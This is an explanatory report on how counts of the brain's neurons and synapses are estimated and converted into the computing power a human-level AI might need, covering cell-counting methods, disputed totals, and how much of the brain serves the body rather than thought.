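# How Many Neurons and Synapses Thought Requires, and What That Implies for the Compute Needed for Human-Level AI

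## What the question asks, and the terms it uses

Forecasters often estimate the computing power that human-level artificial intelligence (AI) will need by starting from the human brain. They count the brain's nerve cells, or more often the connections between them, convert the count into computer operations per second, and then work out when developers will be able to build or train a machine that powerful. Human-level AI here means a system that can do the intellectual work an ordinary person can do.

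The idea is nearly as old as the electronic computer. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) started from estimates of the time for the brain's storage capacity and assumed that higher thinking used only a very small fraction of it. He also noted that parts of existing machines already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. He expected that in about fifty years a computer would fool an average questioner at least three times in ten after five minutes of typed conversation. Later, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil forecast when available hardware would be "equivalent" to a brain. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, working for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, used the brain's computing power as one input in estimating what it would take to train such a system. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of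 the field, ranks Cotra's framework as the most mechanistically rigorous approach it covers, but notes the criticism that biological figures may miss the computation that matters for intelligence.

### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a nerve cell that sends brief electrical pulses to other cells. The human brain has around 100 billion of them, according to *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), an investigation for Open Philanthropy. Branches called dendrites carry signals towards the cell body, and a long fibre called the axon carries them away. The cell maintains a small voltage across its outer membrane. When incoming signals push that voltage past a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charged atoms flow in, and a pulse called a spike runs down the axon. To a first approximation, a neuron either fires or does not, so its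 spikes vary only in timing and frequency. A neuron's firing rate is its average number of spikes per second, measured in hertz (Hz).

The axon splits at its far end into many branches, which meet other cells at synapses. A synapse is a connection through which one neuron influences another. Typically, an arriving spike can release chemicals that cross a narrow gap and raise or lower the receiving neuron's voltage, making that neuron more or less likely to fire. Neuroscientists often summarise the expected size of this voltage change in a single number, the synaptic weight. Weights change with experience, and such changes are among the main processes behind learning and memory.

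A synaptic event, which Carlsmith calls a "spike through synapse", is one spike arriving at one synapse. Most brain-to-computer conversions use it as their unit. A neuron that fires twice a second and has 5,000 outgoing synapses causes 10,000 synaptic events a second. The sum of these rates over all neurons is a crude measure of brain activity.

It is crude because neurons have other ways to signal. Some release chemicals that spread widely through the tissue, and some pass current directly to their neighbours. The brain's non-neuronal cells, which are about as numerous as its neurons, may also play a part. How much these mechanisms add to an estimate depends on how much computation it would take to reproduce their effects.

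### Operations and parameters

Computer processing is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on two numbers that the machine stores in a form like scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine does per second. The European Union's AI Act defines the term slightly more broadly, as any mathematical operation or assignment involving such numbers, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page.

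Carlsmith assumes that some number of FLOPs, suitably organised, could do the same tasks as the brain, not that neurons do floating-point arithmetic. He also assumes that the machine has enough of every other resource, which real machines may not. A computer has to store its data and deliver them to the arithmetic units in time. Memory bandwidth, the amount of stored data a computer can read per second, and similar limits often constrain AI and brain modelling before FLOP/s do. A chip whose rated FLOP/s match an estimate for the brain may therefore still fall well short of what a brain can do.

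An artificial neural network is a program made of simple units joined by weighted connections. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, defines a network's parameters as its learnable weights and biases (a bias is a constant added to a unit's input). A parameter is the closest counterpart to a synaptic weight, so people compare the two counts directly. The comparison is loose. A synapse acts when a spike arrives, whereas an ordinary dense network uses all its connections on every pass. Artificial units also pass on graded numbers, while neurons send all-or-nothing spikes. Some researchers liken the graded numbers to firing rates, in which case one pass through a connection represents several synaptic events. The brain also stores long-term memory where it computes, while a conventional computer has to move parameters from memory to its arithmetic units.

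### What counts as thought

In this report, "thought" means the tasks of reasoning, language, planning and learning. A machine has done one of these tasks if, given the same inputs as a person, it produces work as good as the person's, regardless of how it works internally.

One of Carlsmith's examples of such a task is to read a description of a complex software problem and, within an hour, write code that solves it. Another is to take no more than a week to review a paper submitted to *Nature*, and to do it as well as an average reviewer would. A requirement in operations *per second* makes sense only for a task with a deadline, because a slow machine can perform any number of operations if it has long enough. The standard is a single generic human brain, so one machine doesn't have to match both the best physicist and the best novelist. If a task also needs hands or eyes, only the brain's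 part counts.

This definition leaves consciousness aside, as Turing did when he replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a test of conversation. He granted that there was some mystery about consciousness but thought his question could be answered without resolving it. Carlsmith explicitly excludes consciousness and moral status, which a system that matches the brain's performance might or might not have. Even Shiller (2026), whose interest in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* is moral, identifies candidate minds by observable traits such as stable goals and flexible intelligence, and leaves open whether they have experiences.

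Copying a particular brain is a separate project with different compute requirements. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes the hardware needs of a running emulation as "radically uncertain", because nobody yet knows how much biological detail a faithful copy must include. The range it cites for the human brain spans fifteen orders of magnitude (factors of ten). A machine that only has to do the brain's tasks can leave out any detail that doesn't affect its output.

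### Four quantities that people confuse

"The brain's computing power" can refer to any of four things, and writers often quote a figure for one as if it were another.

The number of neurons and synapses a brain has is different from the number it uses while thinking. Anatomists can estimate the first without knowing what any of the cells do. The second is smaller, because some of the tissue runs the body or steers the limbs, and because most synapses are receiving no spike at any instant. It is also much harder to establish. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which the neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied counterparts of their field's standard methods to a simulated microprocessor, every part of which they could observe and manipulate. The methods revealed interesting patterns but did not produce a meaningful account of how the chip processes information. Researchers trying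 to identify which parts of a brain are thinking have less access to it than Jonas and Kording had to the chip, and the brain is far larger.

The remaining two quantities are the computation that would *suffice* for a machine to do the same tasks and the *least* computation with which any machine could do them. Carlsmith separates them with an analogy. Suppose a town wants to build a brick bridge, and the only bridge anyone knows is an old one across the same river. If the old bridge is made of 100,000 bricks, someone can count them and conclude that 100,000 is enough. If it is steel, someone must first work out how many bricks do the job of a given amount of steel. Estimating from brains is more like the steel case. Either way, the town learns a number of bricks that is enough, but not how few a better design would take, because it has studied only one bridge and has no theory of the limits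 of bridge-building.

Carlsmith judges that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (a million billion operations a second) is more likely than not enough to match the brain at its tasks, given the right software. This figure is an estimate of a sufficient amount of compute, not the minimum. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020), a shorter account of the same work, adds that the minimum could be lower than all the estimates. An AI system that does a task with less compute would show that the smaller amount is enough for that task.

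Paul Christiano, an adviser to Carlsmith's project, expected, however, that on at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. Carlsmith did not investigate this claim. If it is right, a machine that had to match people at everything could save much less compute relative to the brain than one that had to match them at most things, so the answer would depend a good deal on how demanding the definition of "human-level" is.

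The phrase FLOP/s "equivalent" to the brain is also ambiguous, just as the number of bricks equivalent to a steel bridge depends on what the bricks are for. Carlsmith finds several readings of it. The phrase may mean the computing power needed to do the brain's tasks by any method, by a method that resembles the brain's, or with a system that engineers could actually find by training, and these amounts could differ widely. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), which measures the computing of whole civilisations in "brain-equivalents", uses the term as a reference unit and does not claim that a given number of FLOP/s would reproduce a human mind.

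### Running, training and software

Running compute is the number of operations per second needed to operate a finished system. Training compute is the total number of operations needed to train it, which is usually very large. The two have different units because training compute is a total rather than a rate.

Epoch AI's *Estimation* page gives the usual rule of thumb. One pass through a network takes about two FLOPs per connection, a multiplication and an addition. In training, each pass forward comes with a pass backward that works out how to adjust the parameters, at about twice the cost. The total is then

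training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training examples,

where repeated passes over the same example count again. Take the largest version of Llama 2, a language model that Meta released in 2023, with 70 billion parameters. Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one, which comes to about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Producing one token with the finished model takes about 140 billion FLOP. At ten tokens a second, its running compute is about 1.4 trillion FLOP/s, and the operations that went into training would keep it writing for some 19,000 years.

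Running compute can also vary widely for the same parameters, depending on how long the system works on a problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that developers have lately made gains with "reasoning systems", which write out intermediate steps before they answer and so use more computation on each question.

Hardware cannot think without the right program, however powerful it is, and this was the standard objection to forecasts based on hardware alone. Moravec and Kurzweil knew this and offered further arguments. Turing regarded programming as the main problem. He estimated that about sixty people working steadily for fifty years might write the program by hand if they discarded nothing, but he preferred the idea of building a simple "child machine" and teaching it. Modern training is closer to the second plan. It uses computation and data to produce software that nobody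 would know how to write directly, so an estimate of training compute covers part of the software problem. Training also needs suitable data, and which abilities a given kind of training will produce is a separate question.

### The chain of inference

With the terms in place, the argument from brain to forecast has six steps.

1. Count the brain's neurons and synapses.
2. Estimate the share that serves thought, leaving out what handles the senses, movement and basal functions, meaning the work of running the body, such as control of breathing, heartbeat and hunger.
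3. Convert the synapses in that share into operations per second.
4. Adjust for the speed of the hardware. Electronic parts work much faster than neurons, so one arithmetic unit can do the work of many synapses in turn.
5. Go from running compute to training compute.
6. Turn training compute into a date, using the growth of hardware, budgets and the efficiency of training methods.

In its simplest form the calculation up to the third step is a single product:

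running compute ≈ synapses × share serving thought × firing rate × FLOPs per synaptic event.

The fourth step can lead to a mistake, because a figure in FLOP/s already accounts for speed. A machine with faster parts needs fewer of them, but the computation still takes the same total number of operations, and faster parts add no storage for the weights. Speed does help with serial depth, the length of the longest chain of steps in which each must wait for the one before, because a fast machine finishes a long chain sooner. Arithmetic alone does not settle whether a long chain of steps can substitute for a large number of connections.

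Errors in the four factors multiply. If each factor were ten times too high, the product would be ten thousand times too high, though errors in opposite directions would partly cancel. The estimated date when enough compute becomes available is less sensitive to these errors. If the compute available for training grows *g*-fold each year, a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by log 10 / log *g* years, which is a little over three years if compute doubles annually and about a year and a half if it grows fivefold. This assumes steady growth; if growth slows, the same error moves the date by more years.

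## How many neurons and synapses the human brain has

Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, notes that published estimates of the number of neurons in the human brain ranged from 3 billion in 1895 to a trillion in 1981. They settled at 100 billion around 1991, without any clear study to support the figure. That figure is still common, and Carlsmith's report uses it.

The human brain has too many cells to count one by one, so anatomists count a sample and scale up, using one of two main methods.

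### Counting in thin slices

The older method, stereology, counts cells while they are still in place in the tissue. The anatomist slices the preserved brain, selects slices at regular intervals from a random starting point, and measures the area of the cortex (the brain's folded outer layer) on each. Multiplying the sum of these areas by the distance between the selected slices gives the volume of the cortex. The anatomist then counts the cells inside small sample boxes spread evenly through the slices to find their density, and multiplies the density by the volume to get the total number of cells.

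The main risk is counting a cell twice. A nucleus cut in two by the blade appears in two neighbouring slices, and *The Isotropic Fractionator as a Tool for Quantitative Analysis* explains that this error grows with the size of the nucleus relative to the thickness of the slice. Modern stereology avoids the error by counting a nucleus if it lies inside a counting box or touches one of three chosen faces, unless it touches any of the other three. If such boxes filled the tissue, every nucleus would be counted exactly once.

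*Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* (Walløe, Pakkenberg and Fabricius, 2014) reports neuron estimates for 94 Danes aged 18 to 93. The neocortex, the layered tissue that makes up nearly all of the human cortex, had about 23 billion neurons in men and 19 billion in women, with individuals ranging from 14.7 to 32 billion. In men, the cortex of the frontal lobes had an average volume of 213 cubic centimetres and held 36.7 million neurons per cubic centimetre, or 7.8 billion in total.

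Stereology works best where cells are spread fairly evenly. Cell density varies enormously between brain structures, so a whole-brain count by this method is very laborious.

### Dissolving the tissue

In 2005, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent published the isotropic fractionator, a method that gets rid of the uneven density by destroying the brain's structure. Andrade-Moraes, Oliveira-Pinto and colleagues (2013) describe the steps in *Cell number changes in Alzheimer's disease relate to dementia*. They cut the preserved brain into regions and grind each one in a glass tube with salt water and detergent. The detergent breaks open the cells but leaves their nuclei whole. Each brain cell has one nucleus, so the number of nuclei equals the number of cells. They shake the liquid until the nuclei are evenly spread, add a dye that makes DNA glow, and count the nuclei in four small samples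 under a microscope.

That gives the number of cells of all kinds. To find the neurons, they treat another sample with an antibody that sticks to NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of most neurons, and check what share of at least 500 nuclei carries it. Then

neurons = nuclei per millilitre × millilitres of liquid × share with NeuN.

Each factor introduces some error. If 30% of the nuclei in a region belong to neurons, a sample of 500 nuclei gives that share to within about two percentage points either way, which makes the neuron count uncertain by about 7%. The antibody also misses a few cell types, including the large Purkinje cells of the cerebellum, the structure at the back of the brain best known for its role in movement. Missing the Purkinje cells hardly changes the total, because Walløe and colleagues put their number at 28 million, out of tens of billions of neurons. A more serious weakness,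 which *Total Number Is Important* points out, is that the result depends on how accurately someone cut out the region before grinding it up.

*Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number* compared stereology with the isotropic fractionator and an automated version of it in the visual cortex of a single chimpanzee, and found that all three gave similar counts of cells and neurons.

### Where 86 billion comes from

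In 2009 Herculano-Houzel's group used the new method on the brains of four men, aged 50, 51, 54 and 71, who had died without neurological disease or cognitive decline. The brains had an average of 86.1 billion neurons, with about 69 billion in the cerebellum and 16 billion in the cerebral cortex. The rest of the brain, which *All brains are made of this* defines for such counts as the brainstem, striatum and diencephalon (chiefly the thalamus and hypothalamus), had fewer than a billion. The cortex and the white matter beneath it, which consists mostly of long axons, made up 82% of the brain's mass but held only 19% of its neurons.

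Andrade-Moraes and colleagues later counted the neurons of five women aged 71 to 84, the healthy comparison group in a study of Alzheimer's disease. They dissolved only the left half of each brain and doubled the result, which gave an average of 67 billion neurons. The cerebellum had 77.5% to 79.8% of the neurons in 8.1% to 9.1% of the brain's mass. This distribution closely matches the earlier study's, though the total differs.

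Goriely, a mathematician at Oxford, objects to building a universal figure on so few brains. The 2009 paper gave only the average, the spread and the highest and lowest counts, but with four brains that is enough to work out all four numbers: 78.8, 79.7, 90.3 and 95.4 billion. Goriely then calculates how far the average of such a small sample might lie from the average of all men, using the standard formula

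sample average ± *t* × *s* / √*n*,

where *s* is the standard deviation, *n* the number of brains, and *t* a multiplier that grows as the sample shrinks. For four brains and 95% confidence *t* is 3.18, and the interval runs from 73 to 99 billion. The same calculation for the five women gives 61 to 73 billion. The highest count among the women, 72 billion, is below the lowest among the men.

No single factor explains the gap well. The men's brains were heavier, averaging 1,509 grams against the women's 1,291, and scaling up the women's average neuron count in proportion would bring it to 78.6 billion. But among the women, brain weight didn't correlate with neuron count. The lightest brain, at 1,014 grams, had 72 billion neurons, and the heaviest, at 1,403 grams, had 63 billion. Age is also an unlikely explanation, because healthy old people seem to lose few neurons. Goriely also suggests that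 one or both teams may have made an undetected systematic error.

Christopher von Bartheld, who had reviewed the history of cell counting with Herculano-Houzel, replied in the journal *Brain* in 2025. According to the Darwinian Conservatism blog post *86 Billion Neurons in the Human Brain Explain Our Human Nature* (2026), he agreed that it would be absurd to say every brain has exactly 86 billion neurons, since people vary, but argued that rough estimates and ranges are worth having. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defended the figure, stressed how hard it is to count cells in human brains after death, and recommended using such numbers with caution.

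Goriely is right on the narrow point that nine brains cannot establish an average for humanity. Variation between people also doesn't fully account for the results, since the men's average is 28% above the women's, while within the two groups the highest count exceeds the lowest by only 21% and 16%. The dispute matters little for an estimate of computing power, though, because the top of the men's interval is only 1.6 times the bottom of the women's.

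The discrepancy is larger in the cerebellum. Walløe and colleagues cite a stereological study of 19 men that found 109 billion granule cells, the tiny neurons that make up nearly all of the cerebellum's total. That is more than the isotropic fractionator finds in the entire brain. Adding the Danish figure for the male neocortex brings the total to about 132 billion. The chimpanzee comparison doesn't show which method is more accurate here, because neurons are packed far more densely in the cerebellum than in the cortex.

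### The cortex on its own

Most of the later argument depends on the cortex, where neuron counts differ by a factor of two. Pittella (2024), in *The uniqueness of the human brain*, compares four of these counts. Two stereological studies found averages of 16.5 billion neurons in 111 brains and 21 billion in 94 brains. Two studies using the isotropic fractionator found averages of 16.3 billion in the four men from the 2009 study and 10.2 billion in 43 brains.

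The last figure comes from *The influence of age and sex on the absolute cell numbers* (Castro-Fonseca, Morais and colleagues, 2023), which has the largest sample yet for this method. The study left out the medial temporal lobe, which the team had studied separately, but this omission cannot explain the gap. *Do age and sex impact on the absolute cell numbers* reports fewer than 2 billion cells of all kinds in that region, so the total would stay near 12 billion even if every one were a neuron.

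A newer technique does only a little to resolve the disagreement. Plaza-Alonso, Alonso-Nanclares and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-specific cellular composition of mouse primary somatosensory and human temporal cortex*, marked more than 13,000 nuclei one at a time in three-dimensional images of temporal cortex from three people. About 30% belonged to neurons, and there were 1.5 glia (the brain's main supporting cells) for every neuron. The 30% matches the result from the 43 brains, which had 10.2 billion neurons and 23.8 billion other cells. The ratio of glia to neurons is close to that in the Danish brains. The methods therefore agree fairly well on the mixture of cells but disagree on how many cells of each kind there are. A figure of 16 billion neurons is a reasonable middle value, but 10 billion and 23 billion are each supported by a respectable study too.

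### From density to a total for synapses

Synapses are too small and numerous to count with either of the methods used for cells. Instead, researchers photograph tiny blocks of tissue with an electron microscope, count the synapses in them, and multiply the resulting density by the volume of grey matter, the tissue that contains the cell bodies and most of the synapses.

Pronold, van Meegen and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex*, needed such a density for a computer simulation. They took 6.6 × 10⁸ synapses per cubic millimetre and treated it as constant across the cortex. Walløe and colleagues list volumes for the four lobes of the neocortex that add up to 514 cubic centimetres in men and 437 in women. A cubic centimetre is a thousand cubic millimetres, so the totals are

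men: 6.6 × 10⁸ × 514,000 ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁴ synapses

women: 6.6 × 10⁸ × 437,000 ≈ 2.9 × 10¹⁴ synapses.

Both are about twice the most widely cited direct estimate, 1.5 × 10¹⁴ (150 trillion) synapses. *Aging and the human neocortex* (2003) summarises the stereological work on the whole neocortex that produced this estimate. Over the same volume, it implies a density of only about 3.2 × 10⁸ synapses per cubic millimetre.

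Part of the difference could come from applying the synapse density of a few small blocks of tissue to the whole cortex. Another part could come from shrinkage as the tissue is prepared for the microscope. A block that loses a fifth of its length in every direction loses almost half its volume, so its synapse density nearly doubles. Multiplying that density by the volume of a fresh brain gives almost double the true number of synapses. Careful researchers correct for shrinkage, but their corrections are estimates.

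Other figures for the cortex are no more precise. *Scale of the Human Brain*, a survey by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, cites one textbook that gives 6 × 10¹³ synapses and another that gives 2.4 × 10¹⁴. The second textbook assumes twice as many neurons and twice as many synapses per neuron. *Unraveling Brain Microcircuits, Dendritic Spines, and Synaptic Processing Using Multiple Complementary Approaches* gives about 10¹⁴ dendritic spines, the small knobs on which many of the cortex's excitatory synapses sit.

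### Why published totals differ tenfold

Estimates of the total number of synapses in the brain vary more. Scientific American's *The 10 Most Mind-Blowing Discoveries About the Brain in 2025* (2025) gives roughly 100 trillion (10¹⁴), while Aberlin's editorial *Special Delivery*, in *The Scientist*, gives a quadrillion (10¹⁵). Both put the number of neurons at 86 billion.

The low figure is close to the number of synapses measured in the cortex alone. AI Impacts suspects it spread because writers assumed the cortex had nearly all the brain's synapses.

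Many of the high figures seem to come from applying an average for some neurons to every neuron in the brain. AI Impacts traced one of them, 7 × 10¹⁴, to a Wikipedia article that gave each of 100 billion neurons an average of 7,000 synapses. The article's source gave that average only for the neocortex, which has about 20 billion neurons and therefore about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ synapses. Applying it to the whole brain made the total five times as large, even though most of the added neurons were granule cells, which have only a handful of synapses each. Rounding the average up to 10,000 brings the total to 10¹⁵. A pyramidal neuron, the main type of neuron in the cortex, can form about 30,000 synapses, and multiplying that number by 86 billion neurons gives an even higher total of 2.6 × 10¹⁵.

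Estimates from synapse density can mislead in the same way. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* gives nearly 10⁹ synapses per cubic millimetre for mouse cortex and a volume of 1,200 cubic centimetres for the human brain. Multiplying them gives about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ synapses, but this applies a mouse density to the human brain and wrongly assumes that white matter is as dense with synapses as cortex.

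Double counting and age are two smaller sources of confusion. Every synapse has a sending and a receiving cell, so adding up all the synapses each neuron takes part in counts every synapse twice. *On human nanoscale synaptome* therefore halves its product of the number of neurons and the average synapses per neuron. Halving is correct if that average includes both inputs and outputs but not if it includes only inputs, and writers often don't say which they mean. AI Impacts quotes one estimate of about 10¹⁵ synapses for a three-year-old and between 10¹⁴ and 5 × 10¹⁴ for an adult, so readers can easily mistake a figure for small children as one for people in general.

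AI Impacts' own guess is that the adult brain has 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses. It scales up from 1.4 × 10¹⁴ in the neocortex, which has about 80% of the brain's volume and uses about 44% of its energy. Scaling by volume multiplies the neocortical count by 1.3, and scaling by energy multiplies it by 2.3. Neither is a good proxy for the number of synapses. The volume in the first calculation, about 1,000 cubic centimetres, is roughly double the grey matter that Walløe and colleagues measured, so it must include white matter. Brains also use energy for much besides synapses. Still, the result is more believable than a quadrillion, because it doesn't assume that granule cells have as many synapses as cortical neurons.

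### Most neurons are in one place, most synapses probably in another

We can roughly bound the number of synapses in the cerebellum without a direct count by assigning each synapse to the cell that receives it, so that none is counted twice. If 69 billion granule cells receive five synapses each, they account for about 3 × 10¹¹. The 28 million Purkinje cells receive up to 200,000 each, which adds at most 5.6 × 10¹². The total is about 6 × 10¹², or 4% of the direct estimate for the neocortex. The true number may well be higher, because this total leaves out the cerebellum's other cell types and relies on a rough maximum for the Purkinje cells.

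The cerebellum's volume suggests an upper limit on how many synapses it has. In the five women it weighed around 110 grams, which makes it about a quarter as large as the grey matter of an average woman's neocortex. If all of it, including the white matter, had as many synapses per unit volume as the cortex, it would have about a quarter as many in total, or some 7 × 10¹³ at the higher of the two cortical densities. The cerebellum could have more synapses than the neocortex only if its tissue were several times denser in them.

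The cerebellum has about four-fifths of the brain's neurons but probably well under a quarter of its synapses. It therefore accounts for most of the brain's estimated computing power if the estimate is based on neurons and assumes that each does the same amount of work. If the estimate is based on synapses instead, most of the computing power is in the cortex, provided that cells in the two regions fire at similar rates.

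Synapse estimates for the remaining regions are the least certain. AI Impacts knew of no convincing figures for synaptic density outside the cortex. These regions have fewer than a billion neurons, so they would receive at most about 3 × 10¹³ synapses even if every neuron had as many as a large pyramidal neuron.

The table gives a working value for each region and, for neurons, the range of average values across studies. The neuron figures for the lobes were calculated by dividing 16 billion in the proportions that Castro-Fonseca and colleagues found, 34% in the frontal lobe and 22% in each of the others. The synapse figures for the lobes were calculated by dividing the cortical total in proportion to volume, assuming that density is the same everywhere. The synapse ranges combine the lowest and highest estimates above and are rough limits.

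| Region | Neurons (billions) | Range | Synapses (× 10¹⁴) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 86 | 67–132 | 2 | 0.7–4.4 |
| Cerebellum | 69 | 53–109 | 0.2 | 0.06–0.7 |
| Cerebral cortex | 16 | 10–23 | 1.5 | 0.6–3.4 |
| Frontal lobe (part of cortex) | 5.4 | 3.5–7.8 | 0.6 | 0.25–1.4 |
| Temporal lobe (part of cortex) | 3.5 | 2.2–4.9 | 0.35 | 0.1–0.8 |
| Parietal lobe (part of cortex) | 3.5 | 2.2–5.5 | 0.35 | 0.1–0.8 |
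| Occipital lobe (part of cortex) | 3.5 | 2.2–4.2 | 0.2 | 0.07–0.4 |
| Hippocampal formation with amygdala | 0.27 | one study, five women | no count | unknown |
| Brainstem, diencephalon and striatum | under 1 | one study, four men | no count | up to about 0.3 |

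## How much of the brain serves the body, the senses and movement

A person's brain keeps the body alive, makes sense of light and sound, and moves the limbs, none of which a thinking machine would have to do. An estimate of what thought requires should therefore exclude cells that do only this work. The three functions take up very different amounts of tissue.

Basal functions, such as breathing and sleep, keep the body running. Sensory processing turns signals from the eyes, ears and skin into a description of what is there, for example by recognizing a pattern of light as a face or a word. Motor control turns a decision to act into timed contractions of many muscles.

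A program that reviews scientific papers does not need to regulate a heartbeat or steady a hand. It can receive text as characters instead of recognising letters in an image, but it may still have to read graphs. An estimate of the compute it needs can therefore leave out basal functions, but it can leave out the senses and movement only if reasoning does not depend on the same cells.

### Basal functions

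Most of the circuits for basal functions are in the brainstem, the stalk that joins the brain to the spinal cord, and in the hypothalamus, a small region just above it. Cell counts usually group these regions with the thalamus, which passes signals to and from the cortex, and the striatum, which helps to select actions. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) gives 0.7 billion neurons for the whole group in humans. That is 0.8% of the brain's 86 billion neurons, so excluding the whole group leaves more than 85 billion.

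Even this removes too much, because the thalamus and striatum also take part in thinking. The same team counted the parts separately in one African elephant and found 331 million of the group's 742 million neurons in the striatum and 314 million in the brainstem. If the human proportions are similar, the brainstem, thalamus and hypothalamus together have less than half a percent of the brain's neurons.

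A bigger body does not seem to need many more neurons of this kind. An elephant weighs roughly seventy times as much as a person but has about the same number of neurons in these regions, even though its tissue there is nearly five times as heavy. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, a comparison of 41 species, reports that the number of neurons in a primate's spinal cord rises with the cord's length, not with body mass.

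These regions' share of synapses is less certain. The upper limit of 3 × 10¹³ would be 15% of the working total for the whole brain, but the true share is probably much smaller.

### Jerison's extra neurons

A larger animal has more skin to sense and more muscle to move, and the cortex and cerebellum do some of that work. The psychologist Harry Jerison tried to estimate the body's total demand indirectly. In *Animal Intelligence as Encephalization* (1985), he linked intelligence to the neural processing capacity that body size does not explain. He had earlier expressed this surplus as a number of "extra neurons".

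He started from the fact that bigger mammals have bigger brains, regularly enough that body mass predicts a typical brain mass. He treated the predicted mass as the tissue that runs the body and the remainder as available for cognition. *Assessing Relevance of External Cognitive Measures* gives the usual reason, which is that a larger animal needs more brain for survival tasks such as breathing, temperature control and movement.

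The encephalization quotient (EQ) divides the actual brain mass by the predicted one. With both masses in grams, the usual formula for mammals is

EQ = brain mass / (0.12 × body mass^(2/3)).

Because the exponent is two-thirds, a body eight times as heavy has a predicted brain weight four times as large. For a 70-kilogram man, the predicted brain weight is about 204 grams. The average in the 2009 cell count was 1,509 grams, which gives an EQ of 7.4. The elephant's brain weighed 4,619 grams. If its body weighed five tonnes, its predicted brain weight is about 3,510 grams and its EQ is 1.3.

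Subtracting the brain mass expected for an animal's body size from its actual brain mass, instead of dividing one by the other, gives a rough version of Jerison's surplus. The surplus is 1,305 grams for the man and 1,109 grams for the elephant, so the elephant has slightly less even though its brain is three times as heavy.

The predicted mass is the average for mammals of a given size, which may differ from what their bodies require. A cat's EQ is about 1, so subtracting the predicted mass leaves no tissue for cognition, although cats learn and solve simple problems. Schoenemann explains that the reasoning works only if the extra brain mass that comes with a larger body does nothing except maintain that body.

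Slate Star Codex's *Neurons And Intelligence* doubts that a large body needs so much more brain, since an elephant has as many limbs as a mouse, they work on much the same mechanical principles, and dinosaurs managed with tiny brains. A larger body does add some demands, however. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* mentions that keeping the sense of touch equally sharp over a larger skin takes more tissue, and that large animals put resources into predicting their own movements because their nerve signals take longer to arrive.

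Finer senses or more precise movement may explain some increases in brain size without any gain in cognition, as van Schaik, Song and colleagues (2023) point out in *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes*. Stereoscopic vision in primates is one example.

Willemet (2013), in *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals*, considers the EQ unusable for two further reasons. The relation between brain and body size differs among groups of mammals, so no single formula gives the expected brain size. Their brains are also organized differently, so equal masses don't imply equal capacity. For example, cortical grey matter has about 3,700 neurons per milligram in an elephant and 21,450 in a human, so an extra gram of it adds far fewer neurons in an elephant.

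### Absolute size in primates

If Jerison's correction isolates the tissue that serves cognition, it should improve predictions of how well animals do on cognitive tests. Robert Deaner, Carel van Schaik and their colleagues tested this in primates by comparing eight measures of brain size with a general score for cognitive ability. According to *Bigger is smarter* (2007), a university release on the study, the overall size of the brain and of the neocortex predicted the score well, but the measures that corrected for body size did not. MacLean and colleagues later tested 36 species, including non-primates, on two tasks that measure self-control, and found that absolute brain volume predicted performance best.

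*A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* notes that capuchin monkeys have a higher encephalization quotient (EQ) than gorillas but lower cognitive ability.

Relative brain size still has some support. *The evolution of quantitative sensitivity* (Bryer, Koopman and colleagues, 2022) cites studies that link it to tool use, innovation and social learning. The paper's own analysis used data from 672 animals to compare how finely 33 species of birds and mammals could tell two quantities apart. The two strongest predictors were the density of neurons in the cortex, or its counterpart in birds, and a score for general cognitive ability.

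Deaner also thought that some correction for body size was probably necessary. Men have larger brains than women without any consistent difference in IQ, and elephants and whales have larger brains than people. Separating the effects of brain size and body size is hard because the two are so closely correlated. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* calculates that body size explains around 90% of the variation in primates' forebrain neuron counts.

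*Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* proposes comparing species by the number of cortical neurons for each neuron in the brainstem, diencephalon and striatum, instead of using body mass. This ratio is about 2.2 in rodents, insectivores and several other groups, and 23.7 in humans. But it is 27 in the bonnet monkey, a small macaque, so the ratio alone cannot measure intelligence.

It does allow a rough version of Jerison's subtraction in neurons. Suppose a mammal needs 2.2 cortical neurons to run its body for every neuron in those regions. A human would then need about 1.5 billion, or a tenth of the neurons in the cortex. Jerison's formula assigns 14% of the human brain's mass to the body. Neither method removes much from a human brain, however poor they are for ranking species. The large subtractions, if justified, have to come from the cerebellum and the sensory and motor parts of the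 cortex.

### Does the cerebellum think?

Damage to the cerebellum, which has four-fifths of the brain's neurons, disturbs movement. Constantin's *What does the Cerebellum Do Anyway?* describes the signs: slack muscles, smooth actions that break up into separate pieces, a hand that misses its target, and a slow tremor when the patient starts to move. The patient can still move, so the cerebellum seems to refine actions that other regions initiate.

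In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes suggests that the cerebellum needs so many cells because it is "a massive workaround" for the slowness of nerve signals. A spike travelling at 50 metres a second takes 20 milliseconds to cover a metre, and a correction that reaches the leg too late can make an animal stumble.

On this theory, the cerebellum learns to predict which signal the cortex will send in given circumstances, and sends the same signal early. When the cortex's own signal arrives a moment later, the cerebellum uses it to check the prediction and adjust its connections. This is a form of supervised learning, in which a learner receives the correct answer after each attempt. Byrnes described the general idea in an earlier post, *Supervised learning of outputs in the brain*. A machine whose signals travel far faster would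 have little need to send them early in this way.

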